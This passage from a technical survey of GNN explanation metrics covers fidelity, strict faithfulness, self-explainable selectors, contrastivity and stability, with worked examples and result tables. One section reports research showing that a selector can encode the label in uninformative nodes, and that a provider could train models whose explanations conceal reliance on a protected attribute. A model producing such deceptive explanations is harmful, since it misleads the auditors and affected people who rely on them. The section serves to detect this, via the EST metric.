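Some metrics also fail to penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a one-layer GNN labels the nodes of the running example, and two explainers explain the label of node 9, at the end of the chain. Only edge 8–9 can carry a message to that node in one round. One explainer returns just this edge, and the other returns all ten edges of the graph. Removing either explanation cuts node 9 off, so both get the same fidelity+. Robust Fidelity doesn't separate them either, because it deletes each explanation edge with the same probability. At a rate of 0.1, edge 8–9 disappears in 10% of samples whether the explanation has one edge or ten.

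Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. If one edge is deleted, the short explanation always loses edge 8–9, while the long one loses it only a tenth of the time and scores lower. They set the number as a share of the average graph size in the data set. Setting it as a share of the explanation's own size would bring the problem back, and setting it as a share of the individual graph's size would make the score depend on edges outside the explanation.

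They tested this on GSAT, a self-explainable GNN, by enlarging its explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. Robust fidelity+ did not penalize the extra edges and rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

### When the perfect explanation is the whole graph

An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes it. It is strictly faithful if it is both. Azzolin and colleagues prove that strict faithfulness is useless for some GNNs. Their proof assumes a two-class task and an injective GNN, which never maps two different inputs to the same output. It also assumes that the evaluator measures changes in probability and can delete or alter parts of the graph but not add any.

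If a graph neural network is injective, the only strictly faithful explanation of a prediction is the entire part of the graph whose messages can reach it. This is the whole graph for a graph's label, and everything within *L* edges of the node for a node's label in a network with *L* layers. If an explanation omits any of this part, changing what it omits changes the output, so the explanation isn't strictly sufficient. If it includes the whole part, nothing outside it can affect the output, and any change inside it does.

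In the running example, deleting edge 8–9 at the far end of the chain lowers the sum of the node values after two rounds from 97 to 89. An injective classifier's output must then change, even if the score for "house" only falls from 0.9000 to 0.8999, so an explanation without edge 8–9 isn't strictly faithful. The same reasoning holds for any learned weights. Two injective networks of the same depth therefore have the same strictly faithful explanation, even if one detects houses and the other detects chains, so we can't use that explanation to tell what either network has learned.

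The result doesn't hold if the evaluator counts only changes of label, because a drop of 0.0001 rarely changes the label. It also doesn't apply to the many GNNs that aren't injective, such as those with layers that average messages and so can't distinguish two identical neighbours from three. But a network needs injectivity to distinguish as many graphs as message passing allows, so the paper describes a trade-off between a model's power and the usefulness of its strictly faithful explanations. If the evaluator may also add nodes and edges, there may be no strictly faithful explanation at all, since adding the other class's pattern could always change the prediction.

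Azzolin and colleagues accept that explanations can be small and just faithful enough, which is what explainers are already designed to produce. But this makes the highest possible faithfulness score the wrong target. Someone has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller explanation, because the metric doesn't determine that.

### Selecting a subgraph and predicting from it

In a self-explainable GNN, a selector *e* scores the nodes or edges of the graph and picks out a subgraph, and a classifier *g* predicts the label from it, so that $f(G) = g(e(G))$. The subgraph serves as the explanation. In principle it is faithful by design, since the classifier receives only the subgraph.

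Early measurements didn't support this. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) compared self-explainable GNNs with an uninformed baseline in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and concluded that faithfulness depended heavily on the data set.

One cause is that information leaks from the rest of the graph into the classifier. In their 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues list four routes:

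- The selector gives unimportant edges a low score instead of exactly zero, so some of their messages still get through.
- The classifier receives the selector's internal node representations, which already contain information about the neighbours.
- The final readout pools all nodes, including those outside the explanation.
- Extra "virtual" nodes connect distant parts of the graph.

Closing these routes had mixed effects. Restricting the readout to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four. Forcing scores to exactly 0 or 1 raised the RAGE model's faithfulness from 33 to 46 and its accuracy from 82% to 84% on a set of molecules. The same change lowered GSAT's accuracy on a synthetic data set from 92% to 53%, probably because exact zeros make training by gradients difficult.

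These leaks also matter for models that are supposed to ignore irrelevant background. Even if the selector picks exactly the right pattern in every graph, the prediction can still vary with the background unless the pattern is strictly sufficient. Across nine combinations of model and data set, the gap in fit between familiar and unfamiliar graphs tended to be smaller when the model's subgraphs were more faithful and closer to the right pattern (a correlation of −0.83 between the gap and a score combining the two).

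Even when the classifier gets no information from outside the selected subgraph, the explanation may not be strictly faithful, because the selector uses the whole graph. A change elsewhere in the graph can change which subgraph it selects, and that can change the prediction. Strict faithfulness is possible in these models, but only if the selector chooses the same subgraph however the rest of the graph changes.

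### A selector that signals the label

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, show how badly a selector can exploit its view of the whole graph. Each graph in their synthetic data set RBGV contains red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The green and violet nodes carry no information about the label because every graph has one of each.

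A selector can count the red and blue nodes itself, then return the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red, and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn this code for the selector's answer. The model is always right, and the classifier uses only the explanation. Yet a user would conclude that the model relies on green and violet nodes, when its prediction depends on the numbers of red and blue ones.

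The training objective may not discourage this. The paper proves that if every graph contains one such uninformative node per class, and the selector makes all-or-nothing choices, then the coded solution is optimal for five self-explainable designs, including GSAT. Their objectives reward accuracy and limit what the selector may pass on. A one-node code is perfectly accurate and as small as a non-empty explanation can be. Swapping green and violet gives an equally good model with the opposite explanations.

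The theorem shows that the coded solution exists but not that training will find it, so Azzolin and colleagues trained models with an extra penalty that pushed the selector towards chosen irrelevant nodes, such as background patches in images of digits, punctuation marks in sentences and uninformative parts of molecules. The resulting explanations matched the chosen nodes with an F1 score of at least 92% in 11 of 12 cases. This score combines the share of chosen nodes that were returned with the share of returned nodes that had been chosen. The penalty barely reduced accuracy. On MUTAG, GSAT's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.6%. On the digits, the accuracy of a model called DIR rose from 41.8% to 94.7%, which suggests that the code can make learning easier.

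A dishonest provider could use this to hide that a model relies on a protected attribute such as ethnicity. The provider must control the training, as companies that sell predictions as a service normally do. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to return explanations close to the human-defined answer while also relying on attributes the explanations left out. Comparing the explanations with that answer can't reveal the deception.

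### Which metrics miss it

These manipulated models are useful for testing metrics because their explanations are known to be unfaithful. Azzolin and colleagues gave each metric up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. A sufficiency metric rejects the explanation if any altered graph changes the predicted label, and a necessity metric rejects it if any leaves the label the same. Each altered graph goes through both the selector and the classifier. Without rerunning the selector, the test would be pointless, because the classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same code.

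The table shows the percentage of GSAT's planted explanations that each metric rejected, ideally 100. "Swap" replaces the part of the graph outside the explanation with the part outside another graph's explanation. Counterfactual fidelity alters both the explanation and the rest of the graph according to the selector's raw scores. MNISTsp contains the digits, and SST2P contains the sentences.

| Data set | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Swap | Robust fidelity− | Counterfactual fidelity | EST |
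|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12 | 15 | 3 | 11 | 50 | 49 |
| MNISTsp | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 99 | 70 | 68 | 94 |
| SST2P | 51 | 19 | 7 | 14 | 37 | 62 |

The RBGV example explains several of the failures. Robust fidelity− deletes edges, but this doesn't change how many nodes are red or blue, so the selector returns the same code. Fidelity− keeps only the explanation. If the explanation is the green node, the selector counts zero red and zero blue nodes, so blue is not ahead and it returns green again. Fidelity+ removes the green node, which leaves the classifier without the expected code. Its output changes, and the explanation looks necessary. A metric that combines fidelity+ and fidelity− would therefore also accept the green node.

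The last column is the new metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It considers every graph that lies between the explanation and the full graph, and reports the largest change in the output:

$$\text{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\left(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\right)$$

Suppose a graph has four blue and three red nodes, and the explanation is the violet node. One of the graphs between the explanation and the full graph lacks two of the blue nodes. Red nodes now outnumber blue ones, so the selector switches to green and the prediction flips, even though the violet node is still present. EST would also flag the explanation that shows the house without its floor. Robust Fidelity averages over many graphs in which the floor remains, whereas EST reports the worst case, a drop of 0.78.

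There are too many graphs in between to test them all, so EST tests a sample. With 50 graphs per explanation, it still missed about half the planted explanations on RBGV. With larger samples, its rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other metrics either did not improve or levelled off around 17%.

A metric that rejected everything would get a perfect score in this table, so it also matters whether EST accepts good explanations. Azzolin and colleagues report that it accepted explanations containing all the relevant information, some of which the swap metric and counterfactual fidelity wrongly rejected. But distribution shift can cause EST to wrongly reject good explanations too. Its designers tolerate these false alarms because they consider it worse to deceive a user. EST also can't detect surplus material, so, like fidelity−, it gives the whole graph a perfect score.

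### The same failure without an attacker

Models can also learn such codes on their own. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs normally, but with settings that favoured small explanations, and measured how many explanations each metric rejected.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by fidelity− (%) | What the explanations marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
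| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | background |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | the digit |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | single atoms |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | emotional words |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |

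The results for the two digit models are the most convincing. On the same data, EST rejected almost every explanation that marked the background and almost none that marked the digit, so it was responding to the explanations and not just to the removal of image patches. The MUTAG result is harder to interpret, because distribution shift could account for some of the rejections. The last row shows a failure that EST fails to catch, since an explanation that selects nothing gets a perfect score.

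The table doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The settings made it more likely, especially for DIR, which could keep only 10% of each graph on SST2P instead of its usual 60%. On MNISTsp the model with the worse explanations was also less accurate, but accuracy didn't reveal the problem on SST2P, where all three models were within two percentage points of each other.

### Models whose computation supplies the explanation

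One remedy is to use another kind of explanation for rules that a subgraph can't express. For example, no small piece of an RBGV graph shows that blue nodes outnumber red ones. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) compares the explanations of some popular self-explainable models with prime implicants, which are minimal parts of an input that guarantee the prediction. The two match for a restricted family of tasks, but otherwise the models' explanations can be less informative than prime implicants. The paper adds a simple linear classifier as a second channel alongside the subgraph selector. On a task that combined a motif with a counting rule, the subgraph selector could handle the motif and the linear classifier the count, and in some settings faithfulness improved almost tenfold. On a task that depended only on motifs, the extra channel made little difference.

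Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, published in May 2026, do without a selector. They build the network so that its output is a sum of contributions from the input nodes and their features. The usual layers give way to B-cos transforms, which respond strongly only when the input points in the same direction as the learned weights. For an input vector *x* and a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1, the output is

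$$\|x\| \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B} \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\cos(x, \hat{w})\right) = \left(|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}\, \hat{w}\right) \cdot x$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. A network with several layers keeps this form if it sums its messages and has no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output). A single backward pass then gives the exact contribution of every feature of every node.

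Suppose a node has the features (3, 0) and its only neighbour has (0, 4). Their sum, (3, 4), enters a transform with *B* = 2 and the weights (0.28, 0.96). The cosine between the sum and the weights is 0.936, so the output is 5 × 0.936², or 4.38. The node itself contributes 0.936 × 0.28 × 3 = 0.79 and the neighbour contributes 0.936 × 0.96 × 4 = 3.59. These contributions add up exactly to the output, and there is no separate selector that could send a code.

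However, removing a neighbour can change the output by a different amount from its exact contribution. Without the neighbour, the input is (3, 0), the cosine falls to 0.28 and the output falls to 0.24. The output drops by 4.14, although the neighbour contributed 3.59, because removing it also changes the weight on the remaining input. An explanation that describes the computation exactly could therefore lose marks on a fidelity test. The contributions are also assigned to nodes and features, not edges. A house and a ring of five can have identical nodes and differ only in edge 2–3, so a list of node contributions doesn't directly show how they differ.

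Groß and colleagues report small losses in accuracy compared with a standard GIN. On data sets with known answers, their explanations matched those answers better than GNNExplainer, integrated gradients or GSAT did. The comparison with GSAT calls for some caution because they couldn't reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on every data set with their shared architecture. Their argument that the explanations are faithful relies on the algebra rather than on these matches.

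### Explaining a class instead of a graph

The explanations so far concern one graph at a time. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, published in August 2025, want a model to show which patterns it associates with a class in general. Their system, GraphOracle, collects candidate subgraphs by random walks from well-connected nodes. A GNN turns each graph and each candidate into a vector, *z*, and the system scores how close the two are:

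$$\psi(G, S_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_G - z_{S_j}\|^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

With $\theta = 1$, a distance of 1 gives a score of 0.61 and a distance of 3 gives 0.01. These scores are the classifier's only input, and the weights in its last layer rank the candidates for each class. An extra penalty favors candidates that clearly indicate one class.

Liu and colleagues test the result by masking the patterns with the highest weights and checking whether the predictions change substantially. They report that two earlier models with class-specific patterns, ProtGNN and PGIB, fail this test, while GraphOracle does better and keeps its classification performance high. It also trains up to 12.76 times faster because it avoids a slow tree search.

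The masking test shows that the model uses a score, but not that the pattern behind the score matters. A high score means that two vectors are close, and a graph's vector can be close to a house's even if the graph contains no house. Distances to a few reference points can also reveal where a vector lies, whatever those points represent. GraphOracle's classifier could therefore recover the label from a graph's distances to irrelevant subgraphs, and masking one of them would still change the prediction. If the classifier has several layers, the earlier ones also mix the scores, so a weight in the last layer may not correspond to a single candidate. A stronger test would remove the pattern from the graphs themselves and rerun the whole model.

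## Contrastivity between the explanations of different classes

Most explainers can explain both the class a model predicted and a class it didn't. For the running example, one map marks the nodes that support "house" and another marks those that support "no house". If the two maps are identical, they can't show why the model predicted one class rather than the other. Contrastivity measures how much the maps differ. Researchers use two versions of this measure, and a high value is good in one but bad in the other.

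### Nodes flagged for only one class

The first version comes from Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. They convert the map for each of two classes to 0s and 1s, which gives two sets of flagged nodes, $S_0$ and $S_1$. Contrastivity is the number of nodes flagged for exactly one class, divided by the number flagged for either:

$$\text{contrastivity} = \frac{|S_0 \cup S_1| - |S_0 \cap S_1|}{|S_0 \cup S_1|}$$

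Suppose the map for "house" flags nodes 1 to 5 and the map for "no house" flags nodes 5 to 7. Six of the seven flagged nodes are in only one map, so contrastivity is 6/7, or 0.86. Identical maps score 0 and maps with no node in common score 1. Nodes 8 and 9 don't count because neither map flags them. The same formula works for edges.

Pope and colleagues also compute sparsity from both maps together, as the share of nodes that neither map flags. In their example, a molecule has 29 atoms, of which 14 are flagged for one class or the other and none for both. Its contrastivity is 14/14 = 1 and its sparsity is 15/29 = 0.52.

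### The 2019 experiment

The experiment used five two-class data sets. Two contain scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph and whose edges are relationships between them. The scenes are labelled as country or urban in one set and as indoor or outdoor in the other. The remaining three sets contain molecules, labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier (BBBP), inhibit an enzyme (BACE) or activate the estrogen receptor (one task from TOX21). On each data set, Pope and colleagues trained a three-layer graph convolutional network, followed by an average over the nodes and a softmax classifier, which converts class scores to probabilities.

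The comparison covers gradient maps and two other kinds of explainer. Grad-CAM weights the features in a layer by their influence on the class score and adds them up for each node. The standard version uses the last layer, and "Grad-CAM Avg" averages the maps from all three layers. Excitation backpropagation (EB) starts with all the credit at the chosen class and passes it back through positive weights only. It has a contrastive variant, c-EB. The table shows contrastivity in percent.

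| Method | Country/urban | Indoor/outdoor | BBBP | BACE | TOX21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Grad-CAM Avg | 58.41 | 59.93 | 41.06 | 29.22 | 44.03 |
| EB | 29.68 | 68.35 | 50.87 | 60.29 | 49.06 |
| c-EB | 81.46 | 73.41 | 96.97 | 97.04 | 97.23 |

Gradient maps had the highest fidelity on four data sets and tied for the highest on BACE, but Pope and colleagues ruled them out for class-specific explanations because of their low contrastivity. They recommended Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size and c-EB for large ones, where its sparser maps are easier to read.

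### High fidelity from large maps

The fidelity result is weaker than it looks. Pope and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy after occluding every node with a value above 0.01, however many nodes that was. The test therefore occludes more of the graph for a method that flags more nodes, which could by itself increase the drop.

They don't report the size of the individual maps, but their other scores allow an estimate. If the two maps together cover a share *u* of the nodes and have contrastivity *c*, each covers (2 − *c*)*u*/2 on average. This assumes the same cutoff for all three measures, since the paper states one only for fidelity. For the country/urban task, the estimates are:

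| Method | Nodes in either map | Nodes per map | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 88% | 88% | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM Avg | 99% | 70% | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 97% | 49% | 0.25 |
| EB | 39% | 33% | 0.12 |
| c-EB | 41% | 24% | 0.07 |

Ranking the methods by fidelity gives the same order as ranking them by map size. The indoor/outdoor task gives the same result, except that the two versions of Grad-CAM swap places by 0.01.

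On the molecules, gradient maps flagged over 99% of the atoms, so their fidelity measures the effect of deleting almost the whole molecule. On BBBP and BACE, the five methods were still within 0.03 of each other, although deleting that much should give gradients a large advantage. On TOX21, gradients had a fidelity of 0.53 and the other methods at most 0.19. About 87% of the TOX21 molecules are inactive, so a model that predicted "inactive" for every blank molecule would still be right 87% of the time. If the paper computed accuracy over all molecules, a drop of 0.53 means that the model classified many of the blank ones as active. The drop therefore seems to be due more to the unfamiliar input than to the loss of evidence.

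None of this shows that gradients rank nodes badly. To test whether they do, an evaluator would have to remove the same number of nodes for every method.

### Why Grad-CAM's two maps hardly overlap

Grad-CAM's near-perfect contrastivity probably results from how two-class networks learn. The following derivation starts from the paper's equations but is not in the paper.

Let $F_{k,n}$ be the value of feature *k* at node *n* after the last layer, and $e_k$ its average over all nodes. The score of class *c* is $\sum_k w_k^c e_k$, with learned weights $w_k^c$. Up to a constant factor, Grad-CAM's map for the class is

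$$L^c[n] = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k^c F_{k,n}\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Now consider the training. With the usual cross-entropy loss $\ell$, a graph whose true class is *t* gives the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k^c} = \left(p_c - \mathbb{1}(c = t)\right) e_k$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class *c*. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. Each training step raises one class's weight by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. This also holds for Adam, the optimiser that Pope and colleagues used, because it rescales both gradients by the same factor.

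The sum $w_k^0 + w_k^1$ therefore keeps its random starting value, while training changes the difference. Once the difference is much larger than the sum, the two classes have nearly opposite weights. A node with a positive total for one class then has a negative total for the other, so ReLU keeps it in only one class's map.

Suppose the weights are (0.8, −0.5) for "house" and (−0.7, 0.6) for "no house". A node with the features (2, 1) gets totals of 1.1 and −0.8, so it appears only in the "house" map. A node with (1, 2) gets −0.2 and 0.5, so it appears only in the "no house" map. A node appears in both maps only if its two totals are nearly equal, as with (1, 1.4), which gets 0.10 and 0.14.

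If this is right, Grad-CAM's two maps should divide nearly the whole graph between them. Together they did cover between 91% and 97% of the nodes, with practically no overlap. The argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so a network trained to memorise random labels should score about as well.

The derivation also explains why Grad-CAM Avg has middling scores. A node is in only one of the averaged maps if all three layers assign it to the same class. If the layers assigned nodes at random, a quarter of them would meet this condition. The measured values range from 29% to 60%.

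Gradient maps use the same nearly opposite weights but apply ReLU earlier, to each input feature separately. Suppose a node's gradient is (0.3, −0.2) for "house" and (−0.3, 0.2) for "no house". Dropping the negative entries leaves vectors of length 0.3 and 0.2, so the node appears in both maps. Adding the entries first would give 0.1 and −0.1, and the node would appear only in the "house" map. An object in a scene graph has 2,048 features, so nearly every node has some positive entries for each class. Much of the gap between 0.02% and 99.99% may come from whether ReLU is applied before or after the entries are added, so the gap is a poor reason to reject gradients.

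### Empty maps and random maps

An explainer can get a perfect score by leaving one map empty. If it flags nodes 1 to 5 for "house" and none for "no house", contrastivity is 5/5 = 1. The empty map may be right, since the absence of a house isn't located at any particular node. But flagging nodes 8 and 9 for "house" and none for "no house" also scores 1. The 14 atoms in the example molecule would score the same whether they were split between the classes or all belonged to one. If both maps are empty, the formula gives 0/0.

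Pope and colleagues scale their maps in a way that makes empty ones more likely. They normalise the two classes' maps together, so that the values across all nodes in both maps add up to 1. If one class dominates, every value in the other map can end up below the cutoff. Larger graphs also make empty maps more likely, because values spread evenly over both maps would all be below 0.01 in a graph with more than 50 nodes. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes more generally that raw importance values are hard to compare because their scale varies with the model and the graph. It proposes common thresholding techniques and metrics that compare the resulting subgraphs.

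Random maps also do well, provided they are small. If each map flags every node independently with probability *p*, a node is in exactly one map with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and in at least one with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The expected contrastivity is therefore about

$$\frac{2(1-p)}{2-p}$$

The contrastivity expected by chance is 0.95 for maps that each cover a fraction *p* = 0.1 of the graph, 0.67 for *p* = 0.5 and 0.18 for *p* = 0.9. A contrastivity of 0.90 would therefore be well above chance for maps that cover half the graph, but below chance for maps that cover a tenth of it.

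The formula gives a baseline for the 2019 results, which is the score that random maps with the same joint coverage would get. On the country/urban task, c-EB's baseline is about 0.87, which is higher than its actual score of 0.81 and far higher than EB's 0.30. On the molecules, c-EB scored 0.97 against baselines of 0.72 to 0.84, so its maps differed more than chance would explain. Grad-CAM's baseline on the country/urban task is only 0.29, so chance doesn't explain its score of 1.00, but the derivation suggests that the score isn't evidence of insight either.

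Giving both maps a fixed number of nodes prevents empty maps and makes methods easier to compare, but it can make a perfect score impossible. In the nine-node example, two maps of five nodes each must share at least one node, so their contrastivity can't exceed 8/9.

### Classes with evidence in common

Low contrastivity can also be correct. Suppose the model chooses between "house", "ring" and "neither". The five outer edges of the house (all but 2–3) form a ring, so they support both "house" and "ring" against "neither". A good explanation of "house" contains all six edges, and one of "ring" contains the five outer edges. The explanations differ in one edge out of six, so contrastivity is 0.17. If the explainer flags nodes instead of edges, both explanations consist of nodes 1 to 5 and contrastivity is 0.

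Shared evidence of this kind is possible only with at least three classes, because with two, anything that raises the probability of one lowers that of the other.

With more than two classes, the evaluator has to decide which explanations to compare. If the explanation of "neither" is the three chain edges, it shares no edges with the other two explanations. Averaging over all three pairs gives (0.17 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.72. Comparing only the predicted class, "house", with each of the others gives 0.58. If the model had predicted "neither", the second method would give 1 for the same three explanations.

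A low contrastivity score therefore has at least three possible causes. The explainer may not take the class into account, its maps may cover nearly the whole graph, or the classes may depend on the same parts of the graph. An evaluator can detect the second cause from the size of the maps. To distinguish the other two, the evaluator can remove the part the maps share and check whether the model's scores for both classes fall. If only one falls, the explainer has probably copied that class's explanation to the other. This check also helps with a general weakness of contrastivity, which is that it doesn't measure whether the second map is faithful. An explainer could score 1 by returning a good map for the predicted class and the rest of the graph for the other.

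### The correlation version

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the count of flagged nodes with a correlation between edge scores:

$$\text{CST} = \mathbb{E}_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \neq \hat{y}}\left[\left|\rho\left(\Phi(G, s),\, \Phi(G, \hat{y})\right)\right|\right]$$

$\Phi(G, \hat{y})$ is the list of attributions for the predicted class, $\Phi(G, s)$ is the list for another class *s*, and $\rho$ is their Spearman correlation. A lower value is better here because it means the two rankings are less related. This version needs no cutoff and handles any number of classes.

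Wang and colleagues tested seven explainers, including their own RC-Explainer, which builds an explanation one edge at a time. The data sets were Mutagenicity (molecules, two classes), Reddit (social networks, five classes) and Visual Genome (scene graphs, five classes). The last row, which isn't from the paper, gives the estimated score of an explainer that ranks edges at random, which is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi(n-1))}$ for a graph with *n* edges.

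| Explainer | Mutagenicity | Reddit | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.975 | 0.513 | 0.462 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.768 | 0.211 | 0.426 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.690 | 0.945 | 0.417 |
| PGExplainer | 0.202 | 0.145 | 0.421 |
| CXPlain | 0.587 | 0.664 | 0.320 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.343 | 0.061 | 0.403 |
| RC-Explainer | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.306 |
| Random ranking (estimate) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

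None of the seven explainers beat the random estimate on any data set. The estimates use the average number of edges and are probably a little low, since smaller graphs give higher values. An explainer that ignored the model might well have come first in all three columns.

Contrastivity also had no consistent relationship with how well the explanations preserved predictions. On Reddit, PGM-Explainer had the best contrastivity but was second worst at preserving predictions when the model received only the explanation. The rank correlation between the two criteria, computed from the published scores, is 0.57 on Mutagenicity, −0.39 on Reddit and −0.21 on Visual Genome, where a positive value means the criteria agree. These figures are rough because they are based on only seven explainers.

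Grad-CAM went from best in the 2019 experiment to second worst on Mutagenicity. The absolute value in the 2022 measure could explain this, because it treats opposite rankings the same as identical ones. Suppose a graph has ten edges, and Grad-CAM gives five of them distinct positive scores for one class and the other five distinct positive scores for the other class, with zeros elsewhere. The two maps have no edge in common, so the 2019 measure gives a perfect 1. Their Spearman correlation is −0.86, so the 2022 measure gives 0.86, close to the worst possible score. It is unclear whether this happened on Mutagenicity, because the network was a GIN rather than the architecture in the derivation, and the published figures omit the sign of the correlation, which would settle the question.

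A rank correlation also depends on every edge, not just the few that a person will look at. The Reddit graphs have 595 edges on average. If the top 20 edges for one class swap places with the next 20 in the ranking for another class, two explanations of 20 edges have no edges in common. But if the other 555 edges keep their order, the correlation is 0.9995, so the explanations would be practically identical by this measure.

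Wang and colleagues mention a related problem with RC-Explainer, which picks edges randomly once it has found the influential ones. They suggest that these random picks could raise the correlation between classes, but that would happen only if the remaining edges were picked in a similar order for each class. Independent random orders would push the correlation towards 0 and improve the score.

### Conflicting definitions and recent use

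Surveys have confused the two versions. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe contrastivity as the ratio that Pope and colleagues defined, but print the correlation formula and state that lower is better. A reader who applied that rule to the ratio would rank gradient maps first in the 2019 experiment and Grad-CAM last. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) gives a third meaning, the difference between explanations of graphs from different classes, but cites Wang and colleagues for it. Comparing explanations of different graphs requires matching their nodes, and neither the ratio nor the correlation formula includes that step.

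Outside graph research, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) applies contrastivity to language models. It treats the word importances for each of two classes as a distribution and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, where higher is better. With importances of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one class and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for the other, the divergence is 1.17. The divergence is infinite if any input has a positive score for the first class and a score of exactly 0 for the second, so the formula would need adjusting for a method like Grad-CAM, which can produce such zeros.

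*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 works that introduced metrics for explanations, associates contrastivity with plausibility rather than fidelity to the model. That fits the results above. People expect different answers to have different explanations, but a method can meet that expectation without reflecting what the model used. The July 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues has no score for contrastivity.

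## Stability of node and edge attributions under small changes to the graph

Stability measures how much the explanation of a class changes when the graph changes slightly, whereas contrastivity compares explanations of different classes on one graph. If the explanation changes but the model's behavior does not, a user who explains a molecule with and without an irrelevant atom could reach two different conclusions about the same model.

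### The instability score

GraphXAI, the library from *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, scores instability by the worst case among nearby graphs:

$$\text{instability}(G) = \max_{G' \in B(G)} D(M_G, M_{G'}), \qquad D(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

$M_G$ is the mask for the original graph, $M_{G'}$ is the mask for an altered one, and *D* is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two masks are proportional. $B(G)$ contains the nearby graphs on which the model predicts the same label and its outputs, or its internal node representations, differ from those on $G$ by at most a small constant $\delta$. The limit $\delta$ excludes a graph on which the probability of "house" falls from 0.90 to 0.55, even though the label is still "house".

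The evaluator first has to choose what to change in the graph. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, add random noise to a node's features and occasionally rewire its edges. In their 2020 survey, Yuan and colleagues attach two nodes to the neighborhood of the node being explained and leave the planted motif intact.

The location of the change matters as much as its kind. Suppose the evaluator attaches a tenth node to node 9, at the end of the chain in the running example. After two rounds of message passing, only nodes 8 and 9 of the original nine have new values, so the classifier receives the same values for the house as before. If the tenth node is attached to node 5 instead, the values of nodes 3, 4, 5 and 6 all rise. An explainer could easily pass a stability test that uses the first change but fail one that uses the second.

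The changes also aren't always small. The definition in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* refers to infinitesimally small perturbations, but the smallest possible deletion is one edge, which is a tenth of the edges in the running example. Features can change by any amount, yet Agarwal and colleagues apply noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature with a probability of 0.1. A document in Cora has 1,433 features, each 0 if a word is absent and 1 if it is present, so the noise changes about 143 of them by amounts comparable to adding or removing a word.

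After discarding the graphs on which the model's behaviour changed, the evaluator has to align the two masks. Edges present in both graphs can be compared directly. A new edge has no score in the original mask, but leaving it out could hide the most important change, since it may now rank highest. Giving it a score of 0 in the original mask avoids this. Deleting an edge that was in the explanation forces the explanation to change. Evaluators can avoid this by deleting only edges outside the explanation.

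The last step is to take the largest distance, in practice the largest in a sample. Suppose 5% of the permitted changes cause a completely different explanation. A sample of 10 will include at least one of them 40% of the time, and a sample of 50 will do so 92% of the time. Instability scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same sample size. An average doesn't grow with sample size, but it can hide rare failures.

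### Cosine distance, rank correlation and top-*k* overlap

Cosine distance can miss changes that a reader would notice. Suppose the edge mask is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) before the graph changes and (0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2) after. The cosine distance between the two masks is only 0.01, although the top edge has changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.74. The overlap is 0 if the explanation consists of the top edge and 1 if it consists of the top two.

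A small change to the graph could affect the running example's explanation more seriously. In the first table of attributions, edges 2–3, 5–6 and 4–5 had scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.45. Suppose a small change to the chain shifts these scores to 0.50, 0.57 and 0.61, while the other seven edges keep theirs. The top five edges, which originally formed the house without its floor, would now form a five-node ring, the other class's pattern in BA-2motifs.

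| Comparison | Score | Score if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
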